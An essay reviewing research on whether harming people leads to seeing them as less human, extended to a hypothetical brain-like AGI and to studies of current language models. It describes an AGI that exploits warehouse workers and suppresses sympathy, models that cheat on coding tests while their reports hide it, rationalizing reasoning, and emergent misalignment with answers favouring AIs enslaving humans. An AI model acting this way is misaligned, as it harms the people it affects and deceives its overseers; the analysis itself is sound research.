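In the third experiment, 363 people imagined they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would get $2 million for it, while others learned that he recruited poor young women into prostitution. The researchers described him either as John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure, or simply as a "man". People were more willing to hurt the nameless man for money (4.64, against 3.90 for John, on a 7-point scale). When the aim was punishment, the description made hardly any difference (4.04 against 4.13).

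This looks like the predicted contrast, but the interaction was not significant (p = .086). The early experiments on infrahumanization had the same problem. Leaving out a man's name and character may also make him seem unfamiliar rather than less than human.

### A pinprick for ten dollars

The last two experiments are closer to the claim about harm already done, because participants imagined the harm first and rated the victim afterwards. Some imagined pricking a typical stranger's finger with a pin for $10. Others imagined doing it to punish a stranger who was "evil and enjoys making other people suffer". Comparison groups thought about the same kinds of stranger without imagining any harm. The stranger was awake in the fourth experiment, which had 352 participants, and asleep in the fifth, which had 362. These were the average ratings of the stranger's mind:

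| Stranger | No harm imagined | Harm imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, awake, harmed for $10 | 4.46 | 3.91 |
| Evil, awake, harmed as punishment | 3.78 | 3.98 |
| Typical, asleep, harmed for $10 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Evil, asleep, harmed as punishment | 2.98 | 3.60 |

Participants who imagined hurting an ordinary, awake stranger for money rated him as having less of a mind, although nobody had suggested that he lacked one. The drop was about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly three times the largest comparable effect in the studies of animals bound for slaughter. Imagining hurting the stranger as punishment raised the ratings slightly when he was awake, though not significantly (p = .082), and clearly when he was asleep. In both experiments, the effect of imagining harm differed significantly between money and punishment.

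The rise in mind ratings for the sleeping stranger resembles Ward's result for unconscious victims. Participants may have imagined the pin waking him, but that alone wouldn't explain why the ratings hardly changed when the person did it for money, since the pin would hurt just as much. Participants who wanted to punish the person with the pin seem to have been more ready to imagine the stranger noticing.

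The ratings of the evil stranger complicate the contrast. When harm wasn't mentioned and both strangers were awake, participants rated his mind 0.68 points lower than the typical stranger's, a bigger difference than the 0.55 points that came from imagining a pinprick for money. In the survey about drone strikes, participants also rated terrorists' minds lower than civilians', mainly because they doubted that terrorists could feel much love or compassion (3.65 against 4.78).

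People attribute less of some mental capacities to those they think deserve punishment, but in these experiments they didn't lower their ratings further when they imagined carrying out the punishment. Someone who has harmed another person might decide only afterwards that the victim was evil. He would then probably rate the victim as less capable of love, which would count as mind denial on this measure even if he was really excusing the harm by blaming the victim.

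### Which result the replication covered

A replication project successfully repeated one result from Rai's paper, but probably not the pinprick result. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments published in PNAS, and 14 replicated. FORRT lists Rai's paper among the successes. The team tested a single result from each paper and warned that the outcome need not apply to the paper's other findings.

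The sample sizes indicate that the replication tested the finding that people are more willing to break a man's thumb for money when he is nameless. The replication had 855 participants, against 182 in the original, and 182 is half the number who took part in the thumb experiment. Holzmeister and colleagues recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. That would take about 840 people for the thumb finding, but the pinprick effect was so strong that it would have needed no more participants than the original had.

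The replication therefore almost certainly confirmed that people are more willing to hurt a man for money when they know nothing about him. That supports the rival claim that a low view of the victim comes before the harm. The replication did not test whether considering harm lowers people's view of the victim, or whether punishment is different. FORRT records no other replication of the paper, so the evidence on both points still comes from the original participants.

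### Whether people dehumanize those they punish

Other researchers have found that people do dehumanize wrongdoers. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) reports three studies in which participants who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards offenders also dehumanized them more, with correlations from .21 to .37. Rai and colleagues object that measures of this type, in which participants rate whether people are cold, superficial or unrefined, don't separate denying someone's humanity from disliking them.

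Brennan, Enock and Over (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, give some support to this objection. Earlier work had found that people who denied criminals traits such as refinement, rationality and morality wanted harsher punishments for them. Across six preregistered studies, the researchers first reproduced this link and then found that attributing undesirable traits to criminals explained punishment better. People may want a burglar to go to prison for longer because they think he is vicious rather than less human.

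Fincher and colleagues criticized Rai's measure as too narrow because it leaves out broader forms of dehumanization that might be linked to moral violence. In *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018), Rai and colleagues answered that being specific was an advantage. They are right when the question is mind denial, because a broad measure would also pick up disgust and insults. But if a soldier calls his enemies rats while crediting them with cunning, many other measures would count this as dehumanization and Rai's would not.

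### Why the motive matters for exploitation

Exploitation is mostly instrumental. A plantation owner wants the workers' labour and gains nothing from their suffering itself. The same would be true of an artificial intelligence that exploited people because they were useful. The victims have usually done nothing to the exploiter, so it is harder to claim that they deserve the harm. If Rai and colleagues are right, mind denial should be more common in exploitation than in revenge. Jefferson's remark that Black people's griefs were "transient" fits this prediction, since it makes enslaving them seem less cruel without accusing them of anything.

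The 2025 studies of fast fashion don't fit so well with the idea that people dehumanize victims to justify their part in harm. The British shoppers in these studies benefited from cheap clothes, but reading about their part in the harm did not lead them to deny garment workers complex emotions.

A single act of harm can also have more than one motive, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge. An overseer who flogs a man for running away is protecting the plantation's profits, but he is also punishing the man, and so treating him as someone who could have chosen to stay. When setting work hours, the same overseer might think that enslaved people barely feel tired, yet think them cunning and ungrateful when they resist. A single rating of how much mind he sees in them would not capture both views.

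Rai and colleagues suggest that different people may also dehumanize for different reasons. They think comparing Jews to rats may have done less to fuel Nazi officials' hatred than to reduce the German public's sympathy for the victims. The decline in words about experience in Nazi propaganda before the mass killing is consistent with this, although word counts can't show how the public reacted.

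### Imagining harm and doing it

The pinprick experiment is the clearest evidence that considering harm for gain makes people see less mind in a human victim. But participants only imagined the harm, as instructed, whereas dissonance theory starts from something a person has done, usually by choice. The participants had nothing to feel guilty about, and the paper reports no measure of guilt or relief.

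Even if participants took the scene seriously, the harm hadn't happened yet. A person who sees less of a mind in a stranger while thinking about hurting him for $10 may be giving himself permission to do it, as the meat eaters waiting for their roast may have been. Participants might also have guessed how someone who pricks strangers for money would see his victims. A pinprick is so minor that it's hard to see why anyone would need an excuse for it.

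Real harm could have a stronger effect or a different one. Someone who has hurt a stranger may apologise or hand over the $10. Experimenters could test this by paying some participants to take some of another person's earnings and asking others to take the money as a punishment for cheating. If participants who took it for profit then rated the other person as less able to feel, and those who took it as punishment did not, that would be much better evidence that people dehumanize victims to justify harming them.

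### Harm-doers who see themselves as less human

People who have done harm sometimes see themselves as less human, which is the opposite of an excuse. In 2013, Brock Bastian, Jolanda Jetten and others reported four studies in which people who had ostracized someone saw themselves as less human than people who had taken part in an ordinary interaction. Stinglhamber and Demoulin, in *Enlarging the victim's perspective on dehumanization*, note that this effect was stronger among those who thought they had acted more immorally.

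*The Link Between Self-Dehumanization and Immoral Behavior* (Kouchaki, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) also found that people feel less human after immoral acts such as lying and cheating. Four of its eight experiments tested this effect, and three tested whether feeling less human leads people to behave immorally. In several experiments, participants described something ethical or unethical they had done, then rated their own capacity for self-control and emotion. Those who recalled doing something unethical gave themselves lower ratings. Recalling a merely unpleasant experience did not have this effect.

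This result is less surprising given how it was measured. Anyone who has just described giving in to temptation has good reason to doubt their self-control. People also tend to think of morality as distinctively human, so "I felt less human" may mean "I felt like a bad person". The ostracism studies provide some evidence against this, because their results did not depend on participants' mood or self-esteem.

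Researchers disagree about how people behave after they come to see themselves as less human. In the ostracism studies, they behaved more helpfully. In one of Kouchaki's experiments, 134 of 293 people took money they did not deserve. They then saw themselves as less human than those who refused it did, and were more likely to cheat on a later task. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Self-Dehumanization Spirals Into Unethical Behavior*, Kouchaki and colleagues think the results may differ because people are tempted to cheat for money but not to ostracize others. It is also possible that the 134 were less honest to begin with.

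Tang and Harris proposed in 2015 that people see themselves as less human when it is "difficult to rationalize away or justify one's harmful behavior". Stinglhamber and Demoulin develop this by distinguishing harm that people choose from harm they do under pressure. They expect people who chose it to be more likely to see *themselves* as less human, because they have nobody else to blame. They expect soldiers under orders to be more likely to feel that others see them that way, including the superiors who use them as tools. They cite a study of riot police that partly fits these predictions. Officers who had used violence thought that protesters denied their humanness. The officers also saw themselves as less human, but to a lesser extent.

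This proposal complicates dissonance theory's prediction that people who freely choose to harm someone will think less of the victim. They may think less of themselves instead, and a study that measured only opinions of the victim could miss that reaction. Seeing oneself as less human doesn't seem to bring relief, since Bastian and Crimston's *Self-dehumanization* associates it with shame, guilt, sadness and anger. Some of the killers in Rwanda said they had become beasts, and they may have meant it as a confession or as a way of disowning what they did.

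### When each response has appeared

The table lists the statistically clear changes and who showed them.

| Change | Who showed it | The harm |
|---|---|---|
| More mind in the victim | Onlookers | Someone deliberately harms a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse |
| More mind in the victim | People imagining harm | Punishing a sleeping stranger for being evil |
| Less mind in the victim | Onlookers | Someone harms a conscious victim |
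| Less mind in the victim | People imagining harm | Pricking an ordinary, awake stranger for $10 |
| Less humanity in oneself | People who had acted badly | Leaving someone out, lying or cheating |

Ratings of the victim's mind rose only when the victim was asleep or seemed to have no mind, and fell only when the victim was conscious. The victim's condition may therefore matter as much as the motive. Exploited people are awake, so the case of the pinprick for $10 is probably a better guide to how an exploiter would see them than the stories about patients and corpses.

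## Whether a brain-like AGI that exploits people would come to see them as lesser

The pinprick for $10 helps predict how an AI that exploits people would see them only if the AI reacts to people somewhat as humans do. Some researchers hope to build one that does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, studies brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that would learn and form motives much as the human brain does. Nobody has built one, and today's language models learn differently. Byrnes thinks human social drives could be a starting point for making such a machine care about people. He also thinks these drives give people a reason to stop noticing suffering, so a machine that had them might learn to do the same.

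### Giving a machine human social drives

Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, meaning it comes to repeat whatever leads to reward. Reward here is a signal that a mostly inborn part of the brain, the "steering" subsystem, sends when, for instance, a hungry person eats. Another part, the "learning" subsystem, learns from that signal. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses this division as useful for AI safety.

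In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the reward function, the code that decides what earns reward. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) starts from a scenario in which such an AGI already exists and is a "ruthless sociopath". It pursues its reward with no concern for people, and it lies and hides what it has done when that helps. One remedy would be to work out which reward signals make people compassionate and give the machine an edited version of them. Compassionate people exist, so drives of this kind can work. Byrnes knows of no such precedent for the main alternative, specifying the AGI's goals directly.

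People with these drives are often kind, but they have also kept slaves, so if we use human behavior to predict how an AGI would behave, we have to consider both. An AGI with these drives might still behave differently from people, since it would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed. Byrnes also wants to leave out some human drives, such as bloodlust and status-seeking.

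### How Sympathy Reward works

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the name Sympathy Reward to the pleasure people feel when someone they like or admire seems happy, and the displeasure they feel when that person seems to suffer. He had proposed a mechanism for it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It works roughly like this:

1. The brain detects a person from cues such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and switches on a signal that means "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species).
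2. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings. Any feeling that comes to mind at that moment is therefore probably the other person's.
3. A predictor that has learned from one's own pleasure and displeasure responds to this feeling, and so registers how the other person seems to be doing.
4. The circuit turns the result into reward, depending on whether the person is a friend or an enemy and how important they seem. Byrnes thinks a brief rise in physiological arousal supplies the measure of importance.

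Byrnes presents this in words and diagrams. A simplified formula would be:

reward = person × friend × importance × feeling

"Person" is 1 if one has a gut sense of dealing with a person and 0 if not. "Friend" is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so enemies' suffering feels good. Suppose that a friend (1) of middling importance (0.5) seems miserable (−8). The reward is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × −8 = −4, so thinking about her is unpleasant.

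One way to get rid of the −4 is to cheer her up. But changing any of the other numbers also brings relief, and this is why Byrnes writes that Sympathy Reward motivates people to ignore suffering as well as to reduce it. He describes five ways in which sympathy can fail:

- People can think about something else.
- They can attend to the sufferer without a gut sense that she is a person, for example by looking at her deformities instead of her face, or by seeing her as an automaton.
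- They can see her as an enemy.
- They can see her as unimportant, which shrinks their sympathy without removing it.
- They can believe that she is doing fine when she isn't.

The reward signal responds to thoughts as well as sights, so shutting one's eyes is not enough to feel better. Someone who sees a big spider and closes his eyes doesn't relax, because he still believes it is there. Believing that a faraway friend is suffering is likewise unpleasant. To feel better without helping her, a person has to change what he thinks about or how he thinks about it, and Byrnes holds that people drift towards the thoughts that feel better.

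Byrnes uses the word "dehumanization" for these failures in general, but it clearly fits only one of them, losing the sense that someone is a person. People who decide that the sufferer is fine are misjudging the consequences, like the students who underestimated how much their electric shocks hurt. Seeing the sufferer as an enemy is closer to derogation, and it credits her with intentions. Seeing her as unimportant is harder to classify, because it treats her as lesser in an ordinary sense, but people can think a stranger is unimportant without doubting that she feels pain.

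Byrnes is puzzled that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety draws their attention back to things they would rather ignore, and that they have separate drives to love others and to think about them.

Byrnes calls his specific proposals about social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he can only guess where in the brain the friend-or-enemy setting might be. When a commenter suggested experiments to test the theory, he answered that he could easily explain the results whichever way they came out. His account is therefore a good source of hypotheses about an AGI but weak evidence that any of them is true.

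### From a useful harm to a lower view of people

Byrnes writes about suffering from any cause. He doesn't discuss an AGI that caused the suffering itself, so applying his account to exploitation is a further inference. The argument would run like this:

1. Designers give an AGI something like Sympathy Reward, so that people's suffering is unpleasant to it.
2. The AGI also has other goals, and finds that it can advance one of them by using people in a way that hurts them.
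3. It notices their suffering and gets negative reward.
4. Stopping would end the unpleasantness but also the benefit. Registering the suffering less would end only the unpleasantness.
5. Thoughts that make the suffering register less bring relief, so the AGI has them more often.
6. They become a habit, and the AGI settles into a lower view of these people and perhaps of others.
7. It hurts people more readily from then on, because doing so has become less unpleasant.

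Suppose an AGI runs a chain of warehouses and wants money for a new site. It raises the number of parcels workers must pick each hour, expecting some grumbling. The workers write that their backs hurt and that they nearly fall asleep driving home.

To put invented numbers on this, say that the higher quota is worth 3 to the AGI. It regards the workers as friends (1) of middling importance (0.5). It had expected their distress to be −4, which would cost it 2, so the plan looked worthwhile. Their distress turns out to be −8, which costs it 4. It now has three options:

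| Option | Gain from the quota | Sympathy Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the quota and see the workers as before | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Go back to the old quota | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the quota and see the workers as half as important | 3 | −2 | 1 |

For the AGI, going back to the old quota is better than carrying on as before, but caring less about the workers is better still. This is true only because the AGI gains from the higher quota. If it gained nothing, going back would bring the total to 0, while caring half as much would leave it at −2. An exploiter therefore has more reason to stop registering the suffering than an onlooker who could easily relieve it, even though Sympathy Reward doesn't depend on who caused the suffering.

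The AGI needn't do any of this deliberately. It might start reading a weekly injury rate instead of the letters, which is a sensible way to run forty warehouses. It might notice that most workers renew their contracts and conclude that they can't be very unhappy. When some of them plan a walkout, it might come to see them as saboteurs. A year later, it opens the new site with the higher quota in place from the first day.

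Unlike dissonance theory, this argument doesn't require the AGI to think of itself as decent or to have chosen freely, so the failure to find an effect of choice across 39 laboratories doesn't count against it. But the word "justification" also fits less well, because an AGI that took over the warehouses from a harsh human manager, and had set no quotas itself, would have the same incentive to care less about the workers. Since the harm continues, seeing the workers as lesser would ease the AGI's discomfort about last week's injuries and make next week's easier to accept, much as seeing animals as lesser may do for people who eat meat every day.

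### Whether the lower view would last

Byrnes's theory gives a reason to expect weaker restraint. He holds that the brain unlearns any desire that stops predicting reward. If thinking about the workers' welfare no longer brought the AGI pleasure or displeasure, its wish for them to be well should fade.

The same principle could undo the change. If the AGI spoke to an injured worker and the reward signal responded at full strength, she would stop seeming unimportant. The AGI would keep seeing workers as lesser only if it avoided such encounters, which is easy for a manager that sees its workers mainly as figures on a dashboard. A commenter on an essay about empathy describes similar avoidance in himself. He expects he would lose his appetite for burgers if he had to watch how the meat is made, but he likes burgers, so he doesn't think about it.

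A person's view of someone can also be less stable than the argument requires. Byrnes thinks the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two, depending on which side of a person one has in mind. He gives the example of someone calling Genghis Khan's killings catastrophic and then, in the same sentence, admitting that he was a talented leader. An AGI might likewise see a worker as a saboteur while planning shifts and as a friend while talking to her. That would still be bad for her if the AGI set the quotas while it saw her as a saboteur.

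### Whether there would be any sympathy to lose

An AGI without sympathy could read every letter from the warehouse and feel no discomfort, so it would have no need to rationalize the harm by changing its view of the workers. Byrnes compares this to most people's indifference to the welfare of bacteria, and he expects it unless designers find a way to prevent it. The argument about exploitation therefore applies only to an AGI whose designers have partly succeeded. An indifferent AGI would probably be worse for the workers, since it would have no sympathy to restrain it.

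Designers might also install sympathy that responds to the wrong things. A detector for faces and voices might react to teddy bears but not to a worker listed in a staff database. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes treats this as one of the main ways the plan could fail. An AGI with this flaw would fail to see the workers as people from the start, rather than coming to see them as lesser after exploiting them.

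Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues that some empathy should arise without anyone designing it. A learner can't experience every situation, so it has to guess how good or bad a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Its internal description of somebody else in pain overlaps with its description of itself in pain, because fully separate concepts for self and others would need at least twice the storage and data. It should therefore treat the pain of others as somewhat bad too. Millidge expects this effect to be stronger the more similar the two beings are. An AGI would learn from human writing, which should make it more like people, but it would run in data centres and have no human body.

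Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because they look alike, but only until the first bite. Similarly, a baby that likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, until it learns that it doesn't feel other people's hugs. Byrnes thinks this spillover wouldn't last five minutes. The ability to work out what others feel does last, in his view, but a torturer can use that too. Millidge agrees that understanding and caring are separate. He writes that AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect reward-seeking agent, would simulate people's minds to exploit them and feel nothing for them.

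Byrnes and Millidge had already come fairly close to agreeing in the comments under Millidge's essay. Byrnes objected that a brain that expects reward from watching someone eat chocolate would soon correct the mistake. Millidge answered that people do lose a lot of empathy with experience. He thought that where it survives, the brain probably has another mechanism that turns the spillover into real reward, or into schadenfreude if the other person is an enemy. Byrnes's circuit is such a mechanism. Byrnes seems right that spillover alone wouldn't restrain a capable AGI for long, since Millidge's answer also relies on another mechanism to preserve it.

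If Millidge is right about the spillover, though, even an AGI with no designed social drives would start with some sympathy that it could lose. He also writes that mass murder typically requires a long period of dehumanization to suppress people's natural empathy. On this rival account, dehumanization comes before the harm rather than justifying it afterward, but interviews with killers in Rwanda suggest that many people killed without dehumanizing their victims first.

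Byrnes's point about tofu and feta also suggests that a low view of some people would be less likely to spread to everyone. A learner that can tell two white foods apart can also tell warehouse workers from its own programmers. Slaveholders could love their children while thinking little of the people they enslaved. An AGI that exploited one group might therefore remain considerate towards everyone else, including the people who check whether it is safe.

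### Enough sympathy to hurt, too little to prevent the harm

If the AGI had seen the workers as twice as important, it would have expected a loss of 4 and a gain of 3 from the higher quota, and would have left the quota alone. The argument works only if the AGI's sympathy is weak enough to let it go ahead but strong enough to make the result unpleasant.

Byrnes thinks designers would create a different danger if they responded by making sympathy as strong as possible. An AGI with very strong Sympathy Reward would want people to feel pleasure whether or not they agreed to it, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Of the two dimensions of mind, it would care intensely about people's experience and give no weight to their agency, which is also a way of treating them as less than fully human.

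Very strong sympathy could even increase the motive to look away. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. One piece is easy to pick up, but a visitor who finds a dumpster's worth will probably go to another part of the park. If thousands of workers are in pain and the AGI can't help them all, ignoring them may be the easiest way to feel better.

Byrnes expects that some intermediate strength would make sympathy matter without letting it override everything else, though he doesn't know what that strength is. The argument about exploitation also applies at intermediate strengths, so getting the strength right wouldn't be enough to rule it out.

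### The wish for approval

Byrnes relies on a second drive, which he calls Approval Reward, to restrain sympathy. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If the other person seems to feel good, I feel good too, and I come to want her to like me and what I'm doing. Imagined approval is also rewarding, and Byrnes thinks this is how people come to take pride in being honest or kind even when nobody is watching.

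In their letters, the warehouse workers say they are angry with the AGI as well as in pain. An AGI that wanted their approval, or took pride in treating people well, would have a reason to read the letters and lower the quota. Byrnes thinks a related motive sometimes leads people who have hurt someone to punish themselves, since the victim's anger tends to fade once the offender has suffered enough. The AGI might similarly pay compensation or give up some of its profits.

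Pride could also give the AGI more to explain away. With Sympathy Reward alone, it would only find the workers' pain unpleasant. If it also thought of itself as kind, their pain would be evidence that it was wrong about itself, somewhat like in dissonance theory. Byrnes thinks people can escape disapproval in the same ways they escape sympathy, for example by deciding that the critic is an enemy or doesn't matter. He adds that powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers.

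It also matters whose approval the AGI wants. If it admires the warehouse owners and they are pleased with the profits, Approval Reward will favour the higher quota. Byrnes proposes that designers choose whom the AGI admires, but worries that it would then learn to seem good to those people instead of being good.

A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* points out that people can avoid the discomfort of imagining someone's feelings by not imagining them, and that they lose almost nothing by doing so if the other person has no power. A manager whose workers can strike has a practical reason to keep track of how they feel, but an AGI that could replace them all overnight would not. This is probably the most important difference between an AGI and an ordinary human employer.

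In his 2026 notes, Byrnes presents the problem of power as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people are honest partly because they might get caught, and that a far more capable AGI could be certain it wouldn't get caught. If it still craved admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can manipulate. Byrnes says he hates being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them if he is sure he's right. This suggests that he cares about being honest and not only about being liked. He concludes that some such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that designers can't count on getting them automatically.

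### What designers could change

The simplest change would be to fix the friend-or-enemy setting to always be positive, so the AGI would never enjoy anyone's suffering. Byrnes thinks this may be a good idea, and doesn't think an AGI needs spite to stand up to bullies. He mainly worries that an AGI without a major human emotion might be worse at recognizing it in people. But removing spite would do little about exploitation, because a manager can wear out its workers without hating them. In the warehouse example, the AGI always regarded the workers as friends and changed only how important they seemed.

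Designers could also make it rewarding for the AGI to pay attention to people, as Byrnes recommends, which would make people harder to ignore. More drastically, they could stop its gut reactions from changing after training. That would keep it from coming to see people as lesser, but Byrnes sees a dilemma. If the reactions keep changing with new data, the AGI will eventually meet situations in which the training signal no longer matches what its designers meant. If the reactions stay fixed while the AGI keeps learning about the world, they gradually lose their original meaning. For instance, an AGI that had learned to care about tired faces might feel nothing for workers it knew only through text messages.

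Byrnes's optimist hopes that an AGI with foresight would notice its values drifting and resist. A human society can grow callous without anyone planning it, but a single AGI that wanted to stay kind could watch for the change. The hope is reasonable, but the AGI would have to look closely at how it treats the workers, and if the argument about exploitation is right, it would have a motive not to.

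Some of these problems arise because the plan relies on human-like feelings. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not resemble ours as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to do something dangerous. An AGI that refused on principle to injure workers would be less affected by a loss of sympathy. But the essay acknowledges that it doesn't answer every standard worry about such principles, including that an AI with long-term goals will find a harmful plan they don't forbid.

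### Knowing what people feel

A capable AGI would know a great deal about human minds, which might protect people to some extent. Byrnes remarks that false beliefs are unlikely to last long in a smart AGI. He was discussing a different mistake, the assumption that other people share one's interests, but the point applies here too. An AGI with access to medical records couldn't easily keep believing that injured workers are fine or barely feel pain. Literal mind denial may therefore be one of the less likely ways for such an AGI to lose its sympathy.

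The plan Byrnes currently prefers would add to this protection. He would like an AGI that hates being confused, takes pride in telling people the truth, and advises people instead of acting on its own. Such an AGI would have fewer chances to exploit anyone and would be less likely to accept convenient stories. He expects this plan to fail, and prefers it only because the others seem worse.

But an AGI can stop caring about people without believing anything false. It can know exactly how much a back injury hurts and seldom think about it, or think of it only as a cost per thousand parcels. There may also be no fact about a worker's importance that would prove the AGI wrong. Some research shows that people, too, can care less without changing what they believe. Americans wanted less justice for tortured Iraqi prisoners when the torturers were American, but they didn't think the prisoners' families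 grieved any less.

Asking the AGI about its workers' minds could therefore miss the change. If an inspector asked whether the warehouse workers feel pain, the AGI could truthfully say yes. The inspector would learn more by finding out how much profit the AGI would give up to prevent a given injury to its own workers and to similar workers at another company, before and after it raised the quota. If the amount fell only for its own workers, and only once it was profiting from their pain, that would be good evidence that exploiting them had led it to treat them as lesser.

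## What current language models do after acting badly

Today's language models are not brain-like AGI. They learn mostly by predicting human-written text, and nobody has built anything like Sympathy Reward into them. They are still useful here because an experimenter can have a model misbehave hundreds of times under controlled conditions and then question it. Several studies have found behaviour that looks like part of the process by which harming someone leads to a lower view of them, but none measured a model's view of the people it had harmed.

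### An essay about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the essay task that psychologists use to produce dissonance. Their coauthor Eddie Harmon-Jones had defended dissonance theory after the replication in 39 laboratories. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about statistics. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to answer four questions about Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia.

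In the second of two preregistered studies, GPT-4o did this 900 times. In half the runs, the prompt said that it could freely choose which essay to write but that one kind would be more useful. In the other half, the prompt simply ordered one. The January 2025 preprint gives these average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations:

| Essay | Ordered | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
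| About statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with writing the statistics essay, praising Putin raised GPT-4o's rating of him by 0.95 when it was ordered to write and by 1.24 when it had an apparent choice. Criticizing him lowered the rating by 0.81 under orders and by 1.09 with an apparent choice. The apparent choice made the shift about a third larger, but most of the shift also occurred under orders, when dissonance theory predicts that people's views would change little.

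Lehr and colleagues accept that earlier text in the conversation may explain that part. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so a long passage of praise makes more praise likely. They argue that this can't explain why choice mattered. They also had a second model rate the essays and found that differences in quality didn't explain it either.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* and varied who wrote the essay. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay even when the user had supplied it. Someone who was only given an essay has nothing to justify, which is good reason to think the earlier text explains the basic shift.

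Cummins and colleagues did not retest the effect of choice. They argue that it could come from the prompt's wording, since an offer is worded differently from an order and small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model writes. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues wrote that they had only ever said GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and offered new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. A better test would put the same essay after many differently worded offers and orders.

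It is odd that GPT-4o showed any effect of choice, since 4,898 students had just shown none. The model may have learned from decades of psychology textbooks how people are supposed to behave in this experiment. The prompt would have been easy to recognize, because dissonance researchers routinely tell people that they are free to choose but that one essay would help more.

The essays also harmed nobody, and the shift in opinion of Putin was temporary, because writing an essay doesn't change the model and a new conversation starts from the old opinion. A lower view of people could persist across conversations only through further training, or if new conversations included the old text.

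### Excuses in a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to train five versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They rewarded one version for going along with harmful requests and the other four for recommending risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. Then they gave each version written principles that contradicted its training.

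As training went on, the models broke the principles more often, and their reasoning increasingly twisted the principles or played down possible harm. A larger model rated each piece of reasoning from 1 to 5 for how far it was an excuse. One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within a point of the model's. In one case, the trained model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help to combat racism. Bandura would call this recasting the act as serving a worthy cause.

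The models made excuses even when they weren't harming anyone. The version that had learned to be cautious, for example, made them when the principles told it to take risks. All five cases involve a conflict between a trained habit and an instruction. Guilt isn't needed to explain the result, since an excuse is the kind of text that connects an instruction to an answer that breaks it.

The timing of the excuses is also ambiguous. In the four versions about risks and payoffs, the main prompt asked the model to give the answer it thought correct and then go through the principles, so the excuses came after a first answer but before the final one. When the researchers told the models to follow the principles directly, excuses still usually increased with training, though less smoothly.

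In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) looked at which excuses models make, using categories based on a 1957 list by the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza. The list includes "denial of the victim", such as claiming that the victim deserved it. Seven models read workplace dilemmas that offered a shortcut, such as quietly using computing capacity reserved for another team. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when responding as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation.

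Answers that chose the shortcut contained 3.2 kinds of excuse on average, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. Of the shortcut answers, 98% denied responsibility, 94% pleaded necessity, and 44% played down the injury. Denial of the victim was not among the most common excuses. In one answer, DeepSeek called a day's delay for the other team minor compared with "my own survival", which plays down the consequences without mentioning the other team's minds.

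These results show that models can reproduce the excuses people make, but a model told to act like a stressed human will probably copy a stressed human's excuses too. The dilemmas also gave the models little reason to look down on anyone, because playing down a short delay is easier than doubting that colleagues have feelings.

In a second study, the same seven models worked on coding tasks that they could not pass honestly. Five of them cheated, a total of 467 times. In 97% of those cases, the conflict between passing and doing the task as specified appeared in the model's reasoning, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas, yet it cheated on 86% of the coding tasks. A model's answers to questions about its conduct can therefore be a poor predictor of what it does, which matters for any experiment that asks a model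 what it thinks of people.

### Hostility to people in general

The result that looks most like a changed view after harm is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first described it in a February 2025 preprint, later published as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

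The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

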